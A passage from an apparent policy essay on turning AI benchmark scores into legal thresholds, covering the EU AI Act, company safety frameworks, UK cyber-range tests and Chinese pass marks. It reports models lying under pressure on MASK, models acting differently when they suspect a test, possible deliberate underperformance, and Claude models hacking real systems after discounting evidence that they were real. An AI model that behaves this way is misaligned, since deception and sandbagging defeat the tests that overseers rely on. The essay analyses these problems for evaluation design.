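Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control as being at an early stage. One survey he cites lists 144 safety evaluations. Many are narrow, and many use questions written by language models, which can make the results unreliable. He argues that existing tests nevertheless already reveal problems. For example, many models fail more than 10 percent of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard.

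A capability trigger would give developers a reason to make their models look weak, while a safety trigger would give them a reason to make their models look well behaved. They could stay below a threshold for harmful behaviour by making the models safer or by training them to refuse questions that resemble the test. Vanschoren also wants human experts to attack the models, because fixed questions can miss unforeseen harms.

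The legal basis for classifying a model by a safety benchmark is less clear than for classifying it by a capability score. Annex XIII refers to benchmarks of a model's *capabilities*. A test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack fits that wording easily, but a test of whether it tends to deceive users fits less well. The Commission might have to argue that such a tendency is part of the model's impact.

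### What public benchmarks cover

Prandi and colleagues measured the gap between existing benchmarks and EU rules in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025). They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's framework links to systemic risk. More than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, the abilities most closely tied to loss of control.

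Counting questions is a crude way to measure coverage, because a single realistic task in which a model tries to copy itself to another computer could reveal more than thousands of multiple-choice questions. Specialist tests of this kind exist outside the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined. Vanschoren, for instance, cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. The zeros therefore show that a regulator could learn little about loss of control from the scores that companies routinely publish, but not that nobody tests for these abilities.

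### "Similarly safe" models in the code of practice

The final code of practice, published in July 2025, uses benchmarks for a different purpose. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. If a new model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one for a particular risk, the code's safety chapter lets the developer skip some of the work, including independent external evaluation.

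The developer must know the earlier model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score higher than the earlier one on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other change likely to increase the risk.

Without the margin of error, even an identical model would almost always fail. If a developer runs the same model twice on ten benchmarks, and random variation makes each score equally likely to go up or down, the chance that no score goes up is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. But if the margin is wide, a developer could release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and count every one as similarly safe. Comparing each new model with the same original would prevent this.

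Saturated benchmarks cause a more serious problem when comparing a new model with an earlier one than they do for classification. If the earlier model scored 99 percent on a biology test, a much more capable successor can't score noticeably higher because the test lacks questions hard enough to separate them. Under the code, developers should use up-to-date benchmarks and so should not rely on such a test, but someone has to notice that it is out of date.

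### What the Commission has adopted

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

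The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a whistleblower channel, which Hobbhahn and colleagues had counted on for detecting manipulated scores.

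The Commission does not appear to have adopted their formula, a reference model or any other benchmark cut-off. It has published guidelines on which developers the rules cover, and the compute presumption remains the only numerical test for high-impact capabilities in Article 51. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will not take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

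Under Article 51, the Commission can change the compute threshold and supplement the benchmarks without a new statute. It would do so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. A cut-off adopted this way would have gone through a process designed for setting rules. If the AI Office instead asked developers for their scores and treated the result of GPT-4o or another model as the cut-off, the same number could become a de facto threshold without that scrutiny.

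## Test scores in company AI safety frameworks

The leading AI developers have set thresholds for themselves in published *frontier safety frameworks*, although the European Commission has not adopted a benchmark cut-off for AI models. These frameworks describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will add once a model has them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and a company first tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework.

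### What SB 53 makes enforceable

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. xAI, which makes the Grok models, reproduces the statute's definition of that risk in its framework (xAI, 2025). The definition covers a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

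SB 53 doesn't name a benchmark or set a score, but a company can give a research score legal weight by writing it into its framework. If the company then ignores the score, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The company also may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

The company's promise carries limited weight because the company can rewrite it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law requires a company to follow its framework but does not determine whether that framework is safe enough. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording, since a prosecutor can easily prove that a model missed a numerical threshold but would struggle to prove that a company used poor judgment.

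### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI (2025) announced numerical thresholds in its first full framework, published in August 2025. The December version, written to comply with SB 53, contained two. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to keep "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a test of honesty under pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate honesty from accuracy, because a model that gives a false answer may simply be mistaken. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the procedure. The tester questions the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks separately what it believes and compares the two answers. Scale Labs explains that some prompts openly ask the model to contradict its beliefs, while others apply pressure more subtly.

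The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. A model with unstable beliefs can therefore score well, as these invented results for 1,000 questions show:

| Model | Questions with a consistent belief | Beliefs contradicted under pressure | Dishonesty rate | Share of consistent beliefs contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
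| A | 900 | 450 | 45% | 50% |
| B | 600 | 420 | 42% | 70% |

When Model B has a belief, it contradicts that belief far more often than the other model does, yet Model B gets the better score. Both models would meet xAI's limit.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and found that the most advanced ones readily lied under pressure. In a forum post, they present the benchmark as a way to track and reduce dishonesty and call it "only a first step". Tracking dishonesty doesn't require a cut-off, and xAI set the 50 percent limit itself. Its existing flagship, Grok 4, had a rate of 43 percent. Because the questions are designed to provoke lies, that rate doesn't show how often Grok 4 lies in ordinary conversations, and it is hard to say what harm a 50 percent limit would prevent. xAI used the limit as a safeguard against losing control of a model, but that use needs much more support than a test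 of lying under pressure can provide.

xAI exceeded the limit almost at once. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, points out that the company announced Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the August framework, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The post questions why a programming agent should count as a low risk for loss of control.

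SB 53 was not yet in force, and even the December wording would have given xAI a defence. That wording described the thresholds as ones the company "may utilize", and it allowed releases whose expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a benchmark.

Grok 4.20 later scored 27 percent on a modified version of MASK, well within the limit. According to the same system card, the model also complied with 30 percent of the requests in AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. The framework had no limit for AgentHarm.

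### The June 2026 wording

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June contains neither limit and no longer names MASK. It refers to "a set of benchmarks" and states that the final decision "reflects an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", so outsiders can no longer check a Grok release against a published number. The new text borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice, so xAI may have rewritten the framework to suit European rules rather than to reduce its exposure in California.

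xAI still reports a version of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent on "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The card describes the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Excluding role-play is reasonable in principle, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But pressure to lie often comes with a role, such as a company's press officer, so the new grading may discard many of the cases that matter. Nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27 percent reflects a more honest model.

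xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a rise to 1.90 percent. It also states that the model falls below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, although the published framework gives no figures for them. Grok 4.6 answered 67.4 percent of questions correctly on a virology test for which xAI had earlier listed a human baseline of 22 percent. xAI warned that such baselines probably underestimate specialists, but a reader still can't tell how high the threshold is or how close the model came to it.

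In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* criticized company frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits, and urged Anthropic to adopt numerical limits tied to risk. The tie to risk is the most important part of that advice, since xAI's limit was precise but only weakly connected to any particular harm.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

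OpenAI describes its most serious level of hacking ability in words. According to OpenAI, a model can reach the "Critical" threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

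This is much closer to the feared harm than MASK is, but someone has to decide what counts as "many", "novel" or "hardened". OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level.

The rating triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The company also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. SB 53 could make a promise to apply these safeguards enforceable, but OpenAI assigns the rating that triggers them.

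### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published evidence supporting the rating. It had tested OpenAI's models on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where a model attempts a complete attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network, Zero Energy, as more secure than earlier ranges, with no deliberately planted way in.

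AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results were:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
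| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models worked without human help. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

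Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve.

### What the test leaves out

Three conditions made the attack easier than it would be in the real world. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no one defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

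Testers normally switch off the safeguards when measuring a model's abilities, because criminals might bypass them or someone might steal the model. The result does not show how often an ordinary customer could get the same help.

The setup error weakens the evidence about the first stage of an attack. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. However, that comparison is informative only if Sol had the same extra access.

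The absence of defenders limits the conclusion most. A company with a security team may notice an intruder, disconnect the affected machines and change any stolen passwords. An attacker left undisturbed for 15 hours does not need to avoid detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded in 100 percent of simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for Sol, but in only 52 percent of evasion tests, compared with 51 percent for Sol.

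Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". This finding and AISI's can both be correct, because the two testers used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed level. Together, the findings suggest that the model can break into a network with good security settings but no active defence, and that it performed less well against the best-protected systems.

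AISI's result is therefore good evidence for the second route to a Critical rating, a complete and novel attack on a hardened target. It is weaker evidence for the first, since one simulated company cannot represent many real critical systems. The result corroborated the Critical rating that OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra at its launch two weeks earlier.

### How quickly models exhaust hacking tests

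Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI began with public hacking puzzles and moved to its own simulated networks because the puzzles were too simple and rarely represented defensive monitoring. According to AISI, no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Another range, Zero Energy, was solved in November, when AISI first ran the Astra models on it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

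Part of the problem is that tests take a long time to build. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and that newer models then outpaced this estimate. At the estimated rate, the length would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

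A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, which may be enough for a trigger, but not how far past it the model is. Several of the EU's candidate benchmarks have the same problem. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models differ only in time and cost.

A model's score can depend heavily on which version of a benchmark is used. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* relays OpenAI's finding that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. If a safety framework named only "ExploitBench", the company could choose which score to use.

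### Models that suspect a test

A score also loses meaning if the model behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested. The risk is greatest for tests of honesty and good conduct, because a model may be able to infer which behavior the tester wants. On tests of dangerous ability, a model that detects these signs might score below its actual ability.

In xAI's audits of Grok 4.20, the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 9 percent of cases. xAI acknowledged that the model might also suspect a test without mentioning it. Such unmentioned suspicion could make the audits understate misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 9 percent of tests, it will misbehave in about 18 percent of them, close to the real rate. If it recognises 90 percent, it will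 misbehave in 2 percent, a tenth of the real rate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limitations of its safety case the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. Models can also cause harm by mistaking a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

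Training can make a conduct score misleading even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. xAI penalises deception in training, partly in environments designed to provoke it. This training may make a model more honest in general, or only in situations that resemble the test. Similarly, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies across the industry report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them.

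### Effort and computing budgets

*Elicitation* is a tester's work to draw out a model's full ability, for example by supplying good tools and enough time and by removing refusals. The computing budget is the easiest part to measure. AISI let models use up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, typically shorter than a word) on its easier hacking puzzles and up to 50 million on the harder ones. Its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time used the lower limit. An attacker who pays for more tokens may get further than that estimate suggests, and many could afford to, since a typical successful run on Zero Energy cost $168.

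Two xAI documents show how much the test set-up may change a score. The card for Grok 4.5 lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 73.7 percent on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, while the card for Grok 4.6 lists it at 81.8 percent. xAI took competitors' figures from the competitors' own reports where it could, so the most likely explanation is a difference in test conditions. If a framework set a threshold of 80 percent, GPT-5.5 would fall below it on the Grok 4.5 card and above it on the Grok 4.6 card.

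Refusals also distort results. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 2 of 29 tasks in one of xAI's tests of AI research skills. xAI left those tasks out of the score. Counting them as failures would have made the model look less capable.

### Ceilings and floors

Even a well-run test can report the wrong statistic. An average over many questions doesn't show the best a model can do in several tries or the level it can be relied on to reach.

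The kind of score a framework needs depends on the danger. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so hacking tests should measure the best a model can do. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 97 percent chance of producing at least one success.

Honesty and refusal tests should look for a model's worst behavior. Even a dishonesty rate as low as Grok 4.6's 1.90 percent would give a model about an 85 percent chance of lying at least once in 100 similar situations, if each case were independent. xAI originally limited the average dishonesty rate to one in two, but an average provides little information about the worst cases.

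### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic bases the safety case in its August 2026 risk report on a chain of arguments rather than a single score. Its claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably contain most kinds of misbehaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July.

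They based that conclusion more on the models' limited abilities than on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. On this reading, the safety case depends heavily on capability tests and will weaken as models become more capable, even if alignment scores stay the same.

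Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed none, and the conclusions did not change.

METR had much wider access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. To enforce such a threshold under SB 53, the attorney general would have to establish which version applied and then persuade a court that the company had misjudged its own model.

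## How to write a test result into a rule

Anyone who writes a test score into a statute or contract has to decide more than the threshold. Virginia's legislators set theirs at 98 percent but put no limit on false matches, and they tied the rule to a test programme that NIST later renamed.

### Naming a test or a property

A rule can name a test, or it can name a property, such as a limit on how often software reports a false match. A named test is easy to enforce because a buyer only has to look up the result, but whoever runs the test can make the rule stricter or looser by changing the questions. Such changes don't affect a rule that names a property, and that rule can also cover products that the test doesn't accept, such as cloud services. But each company will pick the test that makes its product look best, and the regulator will have to argue about every one.

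A sensible compromise is to write the property and its error rates into the rule and let an agency publish the accepted tests. NIST's fingerprint certification works roughly this way, with error limits in the specification and procedures in separate guidelines.

### China's published pass marks

China has set detailed pass marks for AI services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

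The company writes its own questions about these risks, draws a random sample and counts the acceptable answers. It also checks its training data.

| What the company checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
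| Training data, checked by hand | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept these numbers. The 90 percent requirement is in its main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". Companies it covers, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

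The two refusal limits work well together because a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on the questions it should refuse but fail badly on the ones it should answer.

An average can, however, hide failure on a whole topic. The bank of questions that a model should answer must cover 13 topics, including Chinese history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. If 20 of the 500 questions are about martyrs, a model can refuse all of them and still have a refusal rate of only 4 percent. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain only 20 on misusing personal information, and a model that failed all of them would lose one percentage point. A separate minimum for each topic would catch these failures, but it would need many more questions per topic.

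### How Chinese companies prepare

Besides the published numbers, the process includes tests by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it accepts a company's filing. This is according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Companies give officials test accounts and may have to retrain a model several times. The regulator does not publish its questions. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some may be stuck doing so for a long time.

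Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes what an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times. The company failed its first review without a clear reason, asked its peers what to do and passed on the second attempt after months of "guessing and adjusting".

Companies prepare far more material than the written minimum. They had to assemble 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline, according to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Specialised agencies now help companies pass, according to Ben's Bites' summary of a later Wall Street Journal story. This help could make a chatbot safer or only better at the test, and outsiders can't tell which without published results.

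Few results are public. The regulator does not release the technical details companies submit, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, as China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports. By contrast, NIST publishes every score from its face recognition tests but sets no pass mark.

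The requirements may still have improved some products. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography. The same tests also enforce political censorship. Requiring a pass mark enforces the test's definition of failure, so that definition deserves as much debate as the percentage needed to pass.

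### How many trials are enough

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 randomly chosen questions without a single unsafe answer. Its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, because a chatbot that fails 3 percent of the time has a 0.97^100, or roughly 5 percent, chance of getting through 100 questions unharmed. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence satisfies

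(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which is close to *p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700. Running that many trials is cheap for typed questions, but elaborate tests cost more. On Zero Energy, the British government's simulated company network, a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168, so 3,000 attempts at that price would cost about half a million dollars.

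The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An attacker looks for a question that causes a failure and then repeats it, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on random questions offers little protection.

China's samples are large enough to catch poor models but too small to reliably separate models just below the pass mark from those just above it. A chatbot that truly refuses 93 percent of the questions it should refuse has about a one in ten chance of reaching the 95 percent pass mark on a sample of 300. TC260's document sets no limit on how many samples a company may draw, and a company that tested this chatbot on seven fresh samples would probably pass at least once.

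### Picking the best of ten versions

Developers can get the same benefit by submitting several versions. Suppose a company has ten versions of a face recognition algorithm, and each truly finds 97.5 percent of the people it should. The pass mark is 98 percent, so none of them deserves to pass. A tester runs each version on a separate sample of 1,000 people. Chance alone will spread the scores, with a standard deviation of

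√(0.975 × 0.025 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0049, or about 0.49 percentage points.

The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, or 97.5 + 1.54 × 0.49 = 98.3 percent. A single version would reach 98 percent about 18 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten reaches it is about 87 percent.

The company can do this without cheating, just by keeping the version with the best score and believing that score. The effect would usually be smaller if all ten versions ran on the same 1,000 photographs, because similar versions tend to miss the same people.

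The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new photographs and count only the second score. Its chance of passing then falls back to 18 percent. NIST's limit of one face recognition entry every four months also helps, though a company can still collect ten scores in just over three years.

A regulator could instead require a margin large enough to make a lucky pass unlikely. With a sample of 1,000, a score of 98.8 percent is strong evidence that the true rate is above 98 percent. If ten versions with true rates of 97.5 percent were tested, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that at least one would pass. But a product with a true rate of 98.5 percent, tested once, would pass only about a quarter of the time. Larger samples would reduce both kinds of error, so the regulator should set the sample size and the margin together.

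### Secret questions and changing pass marks

Public questions let anyone check whether a test is sensible, but developers can train on them. Secret questions prevent this, but they can leave a developer unable to tell what it did wrong, as happened to the Hangzhou company. A tester can keep current questions secret while publishing the topics, the scoring method and a selection of retired questions. For a hacking test, even retired questions may have to stay secret until software makers have fixed the flaws those questions exploit.

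Under TC260's requirements in China, the pass mark stays the same, but companies should refresh their question banks at least once a month. This keeps the test current, but 90 percent may be easier or harder to reach with the new questions than with the old ones. A tester can correct for this by running both sets of questions on the same few models and comparing the scores. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities had started building a state-led safety benchmark by July 2026. If officials also wrote the questions, this correction would be much easier than it is when every company has its own bank.

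A fixed pass mark gives companies certainty but soon becomes easy to meet if the technology improves quickly. Raising the mark on a schedule published in advance keeps it demanding without surprising anyone. The six-monthly reviews proposed for the EU would track a fast-moving field better but would give companies less certainty.

### Laboratory and field tests

Laboratory tests treat every product alike and can take place before anyone is exposed to harm, but they often predict real performance poorly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current AI evaluations have this weakness, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. That article, on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends testing throughout a system's life.

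Field tests measure what a buyer cares about, but they come late and their conditions differ between customers. A vendor whose cameras hang in dark car parks will look worse than one whose cameras hang in airports. The US approach to automatic telephone captions combined laboratory and field testing by granting conditional certification and then checking real calls. This approach suits harms that are small and reversible. Nobody should find out from use whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so rules for dangers of that kind have to rely mostly on laboratory tests. Incident reports after release can only correct the mistakes in those tests.

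### Who tests and who decides

Companies know their own products best and can test them most cheaply. TC260 lets a company assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. The signatures make someone answerable for a false report but don't make the test questions harder.

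*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares two ways of checking frontier models in the United States. One is to use the government's own centre, CAISI, which has easy access to classified information and would have a clear role. But its budget is $15 million a year, while Sexton wants at least $100 million, and a White House that controls the centre could block a company's model for political reasons. The other is to use private auditors licensed by the government, who might work faster and be more independent of politicians but would depend on fees from the companies they audit.

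The person who tests a model doesn't have to be the one who decides whether to restrict it. Sexton points out that the bills in Congress as of August required auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, after which the Commerce Secretary could restrict the model. The bills didn't require anyone to decide before release whether the model was safe enough. Separating the two jobs works best if the tester's findings are public. A regulator could also pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to companies, which would remove the auditor's reason to please its client.

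### Expiry dates

A product's approval should expire because products and tests both change. NIST's five-year limit on fingerprint submissions sets an expiry date. The Chinese standard requires companies to have a procedure for reassessing a model after an important update. This tracks actual changes better, but it lets the company decide which updates are important. A rule that used both would cover a product that changes a little every month but never has an "important" update.

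Restrictions should expire too. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to have a time limit and be as reversible as possible, so that officials have to justify extending it.

An expiry date on the rule itself is riskier. It forces legislators to review the rule, but they may have no evidence to review. Virginia's police reported no searches, and the accuracy requirement for the State Police ended when the law expired. A legislature that sets such a date should say what evidence it wants by then and which rule applies if it fails to act.

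### Appeals

Appeals protect companies from mistakes and improve the test. In the TREC document search evaluation, teams could challenge the reviewers' marks, and the organisers corrected the answer key as a result. A useful right of appeal gives the company written reasons, the topics on which its product failed and a retest on new questions. The number of retests should be limited, because otherwise a company could keep retaking the test until it passed by chance.

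If the questions are secret, a reviewer with a security clearance can check disputed answers without showing the questions to the company. The US classified benchmark has no published procedure for this.

### When a low score benefits the developer

Most of the advice above assumes that developers want high scores. A trigger, where they may prefer low ones, reverses several of the choices.

| Design choice | Pass mark | Trigger |
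|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Limit them or retest the winner | Allow many and count the highest score |
| Result too close to call | Product has not passed | Model is covered |
| Set-up | The product as customers get it | Safeguards off, good tools and ample computing |
| Refused or crashed task | Counts as a failure | Tester fixes the problem and runs it again |
| Line over time | Can rise as products improve | Stays at the level where the danger begins |
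| Who needs an appeal | The developer | Also outsiders who doubt a low score |

Selecting the best result inflates a score used as a pass mark, but it is useful for a trigger, so a tester should try ten approaches and keep the most successful. The burden of proof also reverses, so a developer who wants an exemption should have to show that even the highest plausible success rate is below the threshold. A model that fails all 100 attempts at a hacking task might still succeed 3 percent of the time, and an attacker can make many attempts.

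When a product must reach a minimum score, self-assessment is a reasonable way to save resources if officials retest some products with their own questions. It is much less reliable when a high score triggers extra requirements, because a repeat test exposes an inflated score more easily than a deflated one. To find a hidden ability, the tester needs access to the model as it was before safety training and permission to train it further.

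A developer is unlikely to appeal a score for being too low, so the rule must let someone else, such as a whistleblower or a rival laboratory, ask for a second test.

### Declaring the assumptions

A developer below a trigger is in effect arguing that its model can't do something dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what that argument needs. Testers think of ways a model could cause harm, design simpler tasks to stand in for them and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can't, they conclude that it is safe. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

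- The testers have considered every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the simpler task would also fail at the dangerous one.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Predicting the danger of future models requires seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does, leaving developers time to stop. Barnett and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see no way to predict how long that gap will be, or whether there will be one.

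Under one proposal, regulation would require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them, except where publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

A high score on the tests can't make up for a weak assumption. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent confident in each of the three assumptions above, and the assumptions are independent. The chance that all three hold is 0.9^3, or about 73 percent. To be 95 percent confident that all three hold, the reviewers would need more than 98 percent confidence in each. Running another 3,000 trials of the same task would not make them more confident in any of the assumptions.

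Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about criminals misusing a model, since testers can have better access to it than the public does. They doubt that anyone can currently justify the assumptions about models that cause harm on their own initiative, partly because a model might deliberately underperform. They want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Applied literally, this could halt work even on a model that had passed every test. People who think a catastrophe is plausible may welcome that result, but those who think it remote will see a ban presented as a reporting duty.

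Publishing the assumptions would be worthwhile even if no one had the power to halt development. A reader who learned that a company had tested for only three kinds of attack would know to ask about the others.

### Safety cases and numerical limits

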